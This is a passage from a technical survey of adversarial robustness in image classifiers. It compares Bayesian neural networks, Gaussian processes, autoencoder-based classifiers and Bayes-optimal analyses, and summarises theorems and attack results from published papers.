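p(y | x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η)

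where α is a scale. When no autoencoder can reproduce the image, all the exponentials are tiny compared with the constant η, and the prediction becomes uniform. The researchers started from random noise and searched for images that the model would classify with at least 90% confidence. They found such images for an ordinary network and for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one, but not for ABS.

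Robust accuracy depended heavily on the norm. The figures below use the most successful of many attacks on each image, including one designed for ABS. The binary version of ABS rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying.

| MNIST classifier | Unaltered | ℓ2, ρ = 1.5 | ℓ∞, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour on pixels | 96.9% | 53% | 22% |
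| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% |

These figures count every wrong label as an error, even when the model is unsure, so ABS's rate of confident errors may be lower. However, Schott and colleagues set η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the model would therefore give no confident answer for about half of these digits.

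The search for codes also blocks ordinary gradients, which may have made ABS look stronger than it is. Schott and colleagues derived an attack-independent guarantee, with an average ℓ2 radius of 0.69, that holds if their search finds the best code. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would also work on ABS. A preliminary version of ABS for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on ordinary images, so it failed the first condition.

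Diffusion models generate far better images than these autoencoders, and researchers have used them both as generative classifiers and to clean up attacked images before classification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that early evaluations overestimated the gains in robustness, partly because randomness and heavy computation make these models hard to attack properly. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the leading entries on RobustBench, a benchmark of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.

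### Attacks on Gaussian process classifiers

A GP that works directly on the inputs avoids the problems of learned features, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data under a suitable kernel. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues found in *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) that even simple thresholds on a GP's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many cases.

A year later, in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested attacks that targeted the uncertainty as well as the label. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that gave a wrong label with confidence above 0.95 and uncertainty no higher than the original input's. The tasks were binary, such as spam detection or telling 3s from 8s, and they fitted the GPs to only 750 examples. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence was often about 0.948, just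 below the target. On most tasks the altered images still looked like the originals.

Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra change to the images. For 3s and 8s, the average change per pixel was 0.029 when the attacker sought only confidence and 0.030 when the attacker also limited the uncertainty. For 1s and 9s, the two figures were the same.

These GPs fail the second condition because they remain confident at distances where their predictions no longer match the correct label. With so few training examples, large regions between the classes contain no data to correct the GP's predictions.

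The same altered inputs also fooled a BNN. Grosse and colleagues also tested the BNN on adversarial examples made by attacking an ordinary network, and there it tended to be less confident when it was wrong. This pattern reversed on the inputs made against the GP, where the BNN was confident and had low uncertainty on many inputs it misclassified, and had low confidence on some it classified correctly. The BNN only approximated its posterior, so the experiment doesn't show that an exact posterior would fail. But the attacker never used the BNN's gradients, so the attack cannot have depended on them.

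## A different route: attack gradients that cancel in the average

FGSM and PGD both follow a gradient, but Gal and Smith's theorem puts no limit on that gradient. It requires the networks in the posterior to disagree enough to make their average uncertain. Carbone and colleagues focused on disagreement between the networks' gradients, arguing that at a valid input these point in opposite directions and average to zero. A gradient-based attack on the BNN would then have no direction to follow, even if it could fool each network separately.

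### Gradients at right angles to the data

The argument starts with a network that has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold keeps the loss at zero, so any nonzero gradient of the loss must be perpendicular to the manifold. If the manifold filled the space around an input, no direction would be perpendicular to it, and a gradient attack would fail there. An input can therefore be vulnerable only if the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that a low-dimensional manifold makes vulnerability possible but not certain.

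The next step pairs each network with one that has the opposite slope in directions off the data. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, where x₂ = 0, and the true function is t(x₁). Then t(x₁) + c·x₂ and t(x₁) − c·x₂ both fit the data perfectly, but their slopes in the x₂ direction are c and −c. Bortolussi and colleagues generalise this to any smooth, closed manifold. They also prove that infinitely wide networks with smooth, bounded activation functions can approximate both functions and their gradients. Such a network can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be arbitrarily steep in directions off the manifold.

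Both papers state the idea in terms of the loss, but if a network has exactly zero loss at an input, its loss gradient there is already zero, so averaging over such networks has nothing to cancel. A loss is never negative, so zero is its minimum, and a smooth loss has zero gradient at a minimum. For example, the squared loss (f(x) − y)² has the gradient 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), which is zero wherever f(x) = y. The argument is useful only for the gradient of the network's output, which an attacker can follow instead and which the later theorems concern.

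### From conjecture to proof

In the conference version of their paper, Carbone and colleagues presented the cancellation as a theorem that holds for almost any smooth data manifold, given a large enough network and unlimited data. They assumed an uninformative prior, such as a very wide Gaussian, and reasoned that all networks that agree on the manifold then get the same posterior weight.

Pairing the networks makes the average slope zero only if the posterior gives each slope and its opposite the same total probability. If 90% of the posterior has a slope of +1 at some input and 10% has a slope of −1, every network has an opposite partner, but the average slope is 0.8. A flat prior over weights does not ensure equal probability, because more settings of the weights may produce one slope than the other.

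Bortolussi and colleagues make the same point about equal weight. In the journal version of their paper, published in 2025, Bortolussi and colleagues describe the 2020 result as a conjecture and say that they now prove it. Their proof makes four assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, so it is equivalent to a GP.
- The average is over the exact posterior.
- The kernel depends on the inputs only through certain quantities, such as their dot product or the distance between them.
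- The data lie in a linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin.

The last assumption is much more restrictive than the smooth manifold assumed in 2020, and in return the proof works for a training set of any size. With little data, though, the model may be wrong elsewhere in the subspace, and an attacker can still follow gradients along it.

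### The proof for a dot-product kernel

The posterior mean of a GP is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training input:

m(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + a_N k(x, x_N)

The coefficients a₁ to a_N depend on the training data but not on x. This is also true in classification, although their formula is different. If no kernel term has a slope at right angles to the subspace, the mean has none either.

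Take a kernel that depends only on the dot product, k(x, x′) = g(x·x′), and let u be a direction at right angles to the subspace. Since every training input lies in the subspace, u·xᵢ = 0 for all of them. By the chain rule, the slope of each kernel term in the direction u is

g′(x·xᵢ) · (u·xᵢ) = 0

The slope of the mean is therefore zero. For this kernel, the mean in fact stays the same for a step of any size h, because the dot product (x + hu)·xᵢ still equals x·xᵢ.

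The kernel of a wide, fully connected BNN also depends on the squared length of x. For an input in the subspace, the step raises the squared length from x·x to x·x + h². The derivative of h² is zero at h = 0, so the gradients still cancel at the data, but the mean can change after a finite step.

Bortolussi and colleagues claim somewhat more about kernels than this argument supports. Their theorem also allows kernels that depend on the sum of the l-th powers of the coordinate differences, for any l above 1. The argument works for l = 2, the squared distance, but fails for l = 4 when the data lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to this line, but the slope of the sum in that direction is proportional to 2·1³ − 1·2³ = −6.

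They also extend the result to convolutional networks, whose kernels can weight the coordinates in the dot product differently. The weighted sum can be nonzero even when the unweighted sum is zero. For example, (1, −1) and (1, 1) have a dot product of zero, but doubling the weight of the first coordinate makes it 1.

### A step off the line

With the squared-exponential kernel, one can calculate exactly what happens after a finite step. Suppose the training data lie on a line and an attacker moves an input x on that line a distance h at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to every training point rises by h², so every kernel value shrinks by the same factor:

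m(x + hu) = exp(−h²/2ℓ²) · m(x)

The factor is 0.88 at h = 0.5ℓ, 0.61 at h = ℓ and 0.14 at h = 2ℓ. It is always positive, so the mean never changes sign. The variance rises towards its prior value as h grows. With a probit link, the averaged probability therefore moves towards 0.5 without crossing it, so the attacker can lower the model's confidence but cannot change the predicted label.

The label is safe here because the mean decays towards zero without crossing it, not because the gradient is zero. The slope of the factor is zero only on the line itself, and it is steepest at h = ℓ. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, which is almost always off the line, so the gradient is non-zero from its first step. An attack can still remove the model's confidence, as in the earlier example with a single observation, where a step of 0.61ℓ was enough.

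Other kernels that satisfy the theorem allow the label to change. Take an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. Fit it exactly to two points on a line through the origin, with the value +1 at position 1 and −1 at position −2. Starting from position −2, a step h off the line gives the mean

m = −1 + (h − 2·arctan(h/2)) / 2π

The slope at h = 0 is zero, as the theorem requires. But m becomes positive at about h = 9, even though every point on this path is closer to −2 than to 1.

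A step of 9 is very large for training points that are only 3 apart, so this is not an example of an imperceptible change. How confident the model becomes depends on the prior. As h grows, the probability of the wrong label approaches 0.60 if the function's prior variance at position 1 is 0.5, and 0.99 if that variance is 0.005. The gradients cancel on the line for both priors.

### Weights that the data do not determine

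The opposite gradients come from weights that the training data do not constrain. For instance, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the network multiplies the weights attached to them by zero. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for fully connected BNNs with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. If the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, the part of each first-layer unit's weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its prior distribution.

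This gives a shorter proof that the gradients cancel. A Gaussian prior centred on zero is symmetric, so reversing the sign of all the undetermined parts gives a network that is as probable as the original. The new network's output at x + hu is the original's output at x − hu. The averages at these two points are therefore equal, so the average has no slope at h = 0.

The argument does not need infinite width, which matters because infinitely wide networks differ from the ones people use. As *Beyond NNGP* (2026) explains, inference in the infinite-width limit reduces to regression with a fixed kernel, and the network no longer learns features from the data. The argument also covers the averaged probability, whereas the theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues covers only the average score before it is converted to a probability.

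Bortolussi and colleagues used HMC to check their theorem on data along the line x₁ = x₂. In one setting, the average slope at right angles to the line fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512. If the prior treats the two inputs alike, the exact slope is zero at both widths, so the nonzero values come from imperfect sampling.

The cancellation does not require the exact posterior either. An infinite ensemble of ordinary networks has the same symmetry if the distribution of their starting weights does, because training on data in the subspace does not favour either direction away from it. But when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, it did no better than a single network. Although gradients cancel only roughly across twelve networks, the result is a reason not to expect much from cancellation.

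The individual networks remain steep. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks whose first layer is trained by gradient descent on data in a subspace. Training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the data, so it stays at its random starting value. Suppose k of the m hidden units are active at an input, and q of the d input dimensions are at right angles to the data. With high probability, the slope off the subspace is then at least

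√(kq / 2md)

If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.35. A large slope does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the function may level off. But Melamed and colleagues also proved that when q is large enough relative to the number of units, a small step off the subspace changes the label, and that the same step works for many inputs.

A real BNN averages over a finite sample of such networks, so its gradients cancel only partly. With 100 independent samples, the remaining gradient is typically a tenth the size of an individual network's. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny gradient could produce an effective attack if its sign remains meaningful, because FGSM uses only the sign. Feng and colleagues accept the theory of vanishing gradients but reject the experiments offered to support it.

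### Averaging compared with a single network

Averaging also fixes a weakness that an ordinary network may not have. Izmailov and colleagues compared BNNs with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single most probable setting of the weights. With a Gaussian prior, finding it is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes the parts of the weights that the data don't determine to zero, so input changes at right angles to the data don't affect the MAP network's output, whatever their size. Melamed and colleagues also found that such a penalty, or smaller starting weights, makes a network more robust in these directions.

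Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP network was very robust to this noise, but a BNN sampled with HMC was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

A single ReLU unit shows how the average output can change even though its slope is zero at the data. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, 1 + wh), where h is the distance off the subspace and w is an undetermined weight with a standard normal distribution. The average output is 1 at h = 0, 1.08 at h = 1 and 1.76 at h = 3. For small h, the effects of positive and negative values of w cancel. For larger h, the average rises because the unit replaces negative values of 1 + wh with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

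According to Izmailov and colleagues, GP regression typically does not have this disadvantage because its average prediction equals its MAP solution. Averaging is therefore no worse than MAP, but neither is necessarily robust. In the two-point ReLU example, both change sign at the same place.

### Data that do not lie in a subspace

Images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and in 216 directions for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. The remaining directions still contain some variation, and the exact theorem covers only directions with no variation, such as the corner pixels of MNIST.

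The theorem does not always cover a pixel that never varies. Rescaling the images so that black is −1 instead of 0 gives the corner pixels a constant nonzero value. Their weights then act as extra biases and affect the predictions on the training data, so the posterior over those weights no longer matches the prior. The data lie in a flat subspace that does not contain the origin, so the proof for dot-product kernels does not apply. The proof for the squared-exponential kernel still applies because it uses only distances.

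Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for curved manifolds. Under many kernels, only nearby training points influence the prediction, and a gently curved surface is nearly flat over a short distance. Approximate cancellation is plausible if the nearby points all lie on one sheet of the surface, but it fails if another sheet with the opposite label is close enough to influence the prediction.

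The concentric spheres are such a case. Moving outward from radius 1, at right angles to the data, leads straight to the other class at radius 1.3. Every network that fits both spheres must change its prediction over that distance, so their average prediction must change too. Each network has a counterpart with the opposite slope at radius 1, but the counterpart's slope must reverse along the way for it to reach the same prediction at radius 1.3.

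The effect already appears at the data when two points on a number line replace the two spheres. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, fitted to the value 3 at position 0 and −3 at position 1, has a mean with slope −4.6 at position 0, so a gradient attack there points towards the other class. Two isolated points are a smooth manifold of dimension zero, so the 2020 argument, applied to the network's output, would imply an average slope of zero. The later theorem does not imply this, because the only linear subspace containing both points is the whole line, which has no perpendicular direction.

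### Comparison with Gal and Smith's conditions

The two theories ask for different things from the posterior and give different guarantees.

| | Gal and Smith | Bortolussi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unambiguous labels | A linear subspace |
| Model | Shares the invariances of the data | Infinitely wide, with a suitable kernel |
| Disagreement between networks | Large enough to prevent confidence away from the data | Balanced, but of any size |
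| Guarantee | No confident errors, at any distance | No average slope off the subspace, at points on it |
| Attacks covered | All | Those that follow the gradient at the data |

Neither set of conditions implies the other. A GP on a line with a squared-exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1 has gradients that cancel perfectly, but its mutual information never gets high enough to meet Gal and Smith's second condition. Conversely, a GP can be confident only close to its training points, as Gal and Smith intended, and still have a steep slope towards the other class. The number-line example has such a slope, and its prediction becomes uncertain before it changes class.

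The 2020 version also has a counterpart to Gal and Smith's first condition, because it requires zero loss on the whole manifold, which means perfect generalisation. Carbone and colleagues obtain this from unlimited data, while Gal and Smith use invariances. The later theorem drops the requirement, so it does not rule out errors within the subspace, like those Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres.

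Carbone and colleagues found it unclear how to check Gal and Smith's conditions, but they concede that they also know of no rigorous way to measure how close a network is to the limit their own theory assumes. The later theorem's subspace assumption is easier to check, because it requires only a standard calculation of the variance in each direction. The assumption holds at best approximately on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

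## When the best possible classifier is itself fragile

The data may not allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Gal and Smith study when a Bayesian model cannot be fooled, and Bortolussi and colleagues study when an attacker has no gradient to follow, but neither theory covers this possibility. The most accurate classifier possible is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true distribution to give every input its most probable label. If a tiny change to the input flips that label, a model that learns the distribution perfectly will be easy to attack.

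### A tiny feature that decides the label

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two features. The first equals s·y for some small positive s, so its sign always gives the label. The second equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. A rule that uses only the second feature is 95% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its prediction. A rule that uses only the first is always right on unchanged inputs, but a change just above s can flip its prediction.

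Bayesian linear regression fits a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the labels and classifies by its sign. Give each weight a standard normal prior and assume a noise variance of 1. With N training examples in exactly these proportions, the posterior means are

w₁ = s(0.19 + 1/N) / c

w₂ = 0.9 / (Nc)

where c = s²(0.19 + 1/N) + (1/N)(1 + 1/N). As N grows, w₁ tends to 1/s and w₂ to zero. For s = 0.01:

| Training examples | w₁ | w₂ | Accuracy | ℓ2 change that flips an input whose features agree |
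|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.88 | 95% | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 66 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.015 |
| 10,000,000 | 99 | 0.005 | 100% | 0.010 |

With little data, the standard normal prior keeps the model from relying on the tiny feature, because that would take a weight near 100, which is extremely improbable under the prior. The tiny feature dominates the model's predictions after about 4.7/s² examples, or 47,000 here.

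Posterior uncertainty does not reveal the attack. After ten million examples, moving the input from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) changes the score from 1.00 to −0.99, with a posterior standard deviation of only 0.0014. Nearly all the weight settings in the posterior produce the new answer, and their gradients are also similar. The possible inputs span the whole plane, so there is no direction in which the cancellation theorem applies.

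The inference is correct. The input (−0.01, 1) makes up 2.5% of the data, and its label is always −1. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish three definitions of a successful attack: the prediction changes, the prediction differs from the original input's true label, or the prediction is wrong for the altered input. This attack succeeds under only the first two.

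The 5% of exceptions make the model fragile. If the second feature were always right, both rules would fit the data perfectly, and the prior would determine which one the model favored. The weights would tend to 0.01 and 1.00, and an attacker would need to change the input by about 1.

### Optimal classifiers for faces and digits

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier for them. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) instead made their own distributions by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to each of two classes of real images, then drew new images from the fitted mixtures. Each Gaussian varies mainly in a few directions, ten for faces, with slight noise in the others. Since both densities are known, the optimal classifier only has to compare them. They built twelve tasks from photographs of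 faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and three from pairs of digits.

The optimal classifier is provably robust when the classes are symmetric, meaning that all the sheets have the same small thickness and the same spread along their main directions. It then assigns each point to the class of the nearest sheet. If the closest sheets of opposite classes are a distance d apart, then for almost every point, no ℓ2 change smaller than d/2 alters the classification, regardless of the number of dimensions.

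The optimal classifier is fragile when one class is much thinner than the other in some direction. For example, suppose both classes are one-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero, with standard deviations 0.01 and 1. Their densities are equal at about 0.03 on either side of zero, and the optimal classifier assigns everything between those points to the thin class. Every input it assigns to the thin class is so within about 0.03 of the boundary, while most inputs from the broad class are much farther away.

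Richardson and Weiss made symmetric and asymmetric versions of their datasets. For male and female faces, the average change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. On faces, changes averaging below 1.5 were almost invisible, and those around 3 were clearly visible.

They then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric data, where a robust optimum was known to exist. Training a support vector machine (SVM) means finding the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The linear version has a flat boundary, and the RBF version can have a curved one because it uses the squared-exponential kernel. The table gives the average ℓ2 change in successful attacks.

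| Task | Optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all fifteen tasks, the convolutional networks were at least 98% accurate but more fragile than the optimal classifier. Adding layers, filters or training images (up to a million) made no significant difference. The fragility here comes from the learned model, since the data allow a classifier that is just as accurate and far more robust.

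The RBF SVM was more robust but less accurate. Its accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% on the synthetic tasks, and on pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes it was on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional network. Its robustness may also be somewhat overstated, because Richardson and Weiss mostly attacked it with a simpler method than they used on the networks, although the stronger attack gave similar results where they tried both. They did not test GPs with the same kernel, but the result is encouraging for them.

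### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit on robustness that no choice of model or training method can beat. They assume that a generator g makes each image from d independent standard normal numbers, collected in a latent vector z. They also assume that g is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class covers more than half of the data, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

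1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

At η = 2L this is 83%. The proof relies on the fact that, among all regions containing half the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian, a half-space has the least probability near its boundary. Even then, about 95% of the total probability lies within a distance of 2 from the dividing plane. A step of 2 in the latent space changes the image by at most 2L. If images are scaled to have a typical norm of √d, this change is small when L is much smaller than √d.

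The bound also extends to attacks that work on several models. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, the probability that a single perturbation within η changes both labels is at least the bound above minus 2δ. Under these assumptions, accurate networks must share some adversarial perturbations, which limits how much averaging them can help.

On real tasks, however, the limit on robustness is far above what networks achieve. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10. Their bound implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of at most 10% of the image's norm. Changes of 0.02% were enough to fool an ordinary wide residual network, and changes of 0.2% were enough for an adversarially trained one. So such a limit explains very little of these networks' fragility.

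Those figures allow any change to the image. When the altered image had to be one the generator can produce, and so stay on the data manifold, fooling the two networks took changes of 0.6% and 0.8%, still far below the 10% limit. The extra fragility off the manifold is largely avoidable in principle. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if one classifier withstands changes of size r that stay within the generator's range, a second classifier withstands any change smaller than r/2. The second classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that image.

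The limit does not hold if the data break its assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a separate generator for each class need not be smooth as a whole, because the image can jump when the class changes. They also observe that the limit applies to human vision, so if small changes do not fool people, then no smooth, high-dimensional generator describes natural images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a similar theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which requires each class to be spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. They enclosed each class of seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. The box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew. For seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the box filled about e^−80,000 of the whole space. For classes this concentrated, the theorem's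 lower limit on the share of vulnerable images is below zero, so the theorem does not show that any images must be vulnerable. A robust classifier may still be impossible, because the boxes do not show how far apart the classes are.

Attacks nevertheless needed less change per pixel as resolution rose. For one seed classifier, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 change roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture causes the trend.

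Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) provide evidence against the learned model in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, the threshold for ε = 0.1. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. By the same measure, real images of one class varied along about 10. Part of the spread comes from the random starting points, but the spread still means that the network is confident in almost every region of the input space, the opposite of Gal and Smith's second condition. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets of confident images tended to be more robust.

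### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that real image datasets contain many patterns like the tiny feature. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and measure its usefulness by its average product with the label. A feature is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. In the two-feature example, an attack lowers the large feature's usefulness from 0.9 to 0.9 − ρ and the tiny feature's from 1 to 1 − ρ/s, which is negative for any budget ρ above s.

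To test whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
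|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative because the visible content in that training set predicts the new label perfectly. For example, every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that relied on the visible content would get almost every test image wrong. The network got 43.7% right, so it often relied on the invisible changes instead. In the same situation, the Bayesian regression above would rely on the large feature.

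*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the test on medical images and finds that such features are ubiquitous there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a pattern useful for ordinary supervised training may not be useful for other ways of learning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, and that robust networks classify those photographs better.

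Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and found that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. They concluded that fragility is partly a property of the dataset. When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at ρ = 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The paper attributes the gap to fragile features that remained in the "robust" images.

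The same paper separates attacks that exploit features of the data from those that exploit "bugs" peculiar to one trained network. It measures how much an attack on one network changes the averaged prediction of four others trained from different random seeds. Most of the stronger successful attacks affected the other four, but many of the weakest hardly did. Averaging over a posterior could plausibly remove the bugs, but it would not remove weaknesses that come from features all the networks have learned.

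### Classes that overlap

When classes overlap, even the best classifier makes some errors, and an attacker can cause more. Suppose two classes are normal distributions with variance 1, centred on −2 and 2. The best threshold is zero, with an error rate of 2.3%. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.5 can also push every point within 0.5 of the threshold across it. This raises the error rate to 6.7%, and no other classifier does better under the same attack. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves more generally that the lowest possible error rate is higher under attack than without one.

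Only robustness to worst-case changes reduces accuracy this much. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The drop in accuracy does not vanish as d grows if a linear classifier must withstand every perturbation within the budget, but it shrinks like 1/√d if the classifier may fail on some fixed share of them, however small.

Requiring robustness to a small budget need not change the best rule much. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, for a small budget ρ and a rich enough class of classifiers, robust classifiers stay within a distance of order ρ or √ρ of the Bayes-optimal classifier, depending on how regular that classifier is. But in the two-feature example, a budget of 0.02 is already large enough to make the best robust rule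 switch to the other feature.

### The assumption that is missing

In its strong form, Gal and Smith's no-ambiguity assumption requires every valid input to have one certain label, so classes cannot overlap. This excludes the thin and broad Gaussians, because the broad class also produces inputs in the thin one's region.

Theorem 1 can still apply to the example with the tiny feature, because every input there has one certain label for any s above zero. But the safe balls around (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most 0.02. An attacker can change the classifier's confident answer to the opposite one by moving the input 0.02, from one of these points to the other.

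To exclude this case, the theorem would need to assume an explicit margin of more than 2ρ between valid inputs with opposite labels. Some classifier could then keep the right label for every perturbation within the budget. Gal and Smith come close to stating this when they discuss uncertainty rising fast enough "within a region where the function does not change too quickly", but none of their formal assumptions requires such a margin.

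The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between training images cannot establish such a margin. If the example also had a thousand irrelevant features, each +1 or −1 at random, any two training points would almost certainly differ by 2 in at least one of them, so the measured ℓ∞ separation would be 2. Yet changing the tiny feature by 0.02 would still turn a valid input of one class into a valid input of the other. For photographs, the better evidence for a margin is that people give the altered image the same label as the original.

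## Near-exact inference under attack

Researchers have tested these theories on small models and simple images, using HMC and similar samplers as the best available substitutes for an exact posterior. The first results looked very good for BNNs, but several looked much worse after other researchers checked the attacks.

### A linear model on the spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, chose a model simple enough to sample well. They took the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and applied logistic regression to the squared coordinates:

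p(class 1 | x) = sigmoid(w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀²)

Bekasov and Murray trained on 1,000 points with a very broad Gaussian prior, then drew 1,000 sets of weights by slice sampling. Like HMC, slice sampling approaches the exact posterior in the long run. The attacker could move a point anywhere on its own sphere and searched for the position where the probability of the wrong class, averaged over the sampled weights, was highest. They then drew a fresh set of weights and measured the wrong-class probability again at the same points.

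| Method | Average probability of the right class | Worst wrong-class probability | Same points, fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights (MAP) | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Slice sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Slice sampling, prior favouring equal weights | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The attack made the MAP model almost certain of a wrong answer. With slice sampling, the attack never raised the wrong class's probability above 0.558, which is enough to change the label but, with ε = 0.1, is far from a confident error. Gal and Smith's theory predicts this result. The sampled model was still confident on most ordinary points.

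With fresh weights, the figure fell from 0.558 to 0.205, so the attack had partly exploited the particular 1,000 samples. The maximum of a noisy estimate tends to exceed the true maximum, so if the search came close to the estimate's maximum, the exact posterior's worst case is probably below 0.558.

The model in the last row has a suitable invariance built into its prior, which draws all the weights from around one shared, unknown mean. This favours nearly spherical boundaries without requiring them. Coverage and robustness both improved, and the attack no longer found a point where the label changed.

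A bootstrap ensemble trains each model on a random resample of the data, and here it barely helped. Carbone and colleagues explain this by arguing that resampling makes the models differ along the data manifold rather than perpendicular to it. But this attack only moved points along the spheres, so differences along the manifold should have helped.

The experiment did not test garbage inputs, and the model would probably fail on them. Its score along any given direction is linear in the squared radius. If a sampled model scores −s on the inner sphere and +s on the outer one, its score at radius 5 in the same direction is about 69s. The predictions of every sampled model that classifies both spheres correctly along that direction become more confident beyond the outer sphere, so averaging cannot restore the uncertainty.

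### Manifold MNIST

To test whether uncertainty rises where data are rare, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability density they knew. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST with a two-number code, and kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They placed a small Gaussian bump on each code and added up the bumps to get a density for each digit. They then drew 5,000 codes from the combined density and decoded them into a training set of images called Manifold MNIST. Some of these images are halfway between two digits, so the set breaks the theorem's no-ambiguity assumption.

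The first attack was on an ordinary LeNet, a small convolutional network. As the images became adversarial, their density fell, even while they still resembled the originals. So in this setting, adversarial images lie off the data manifold.

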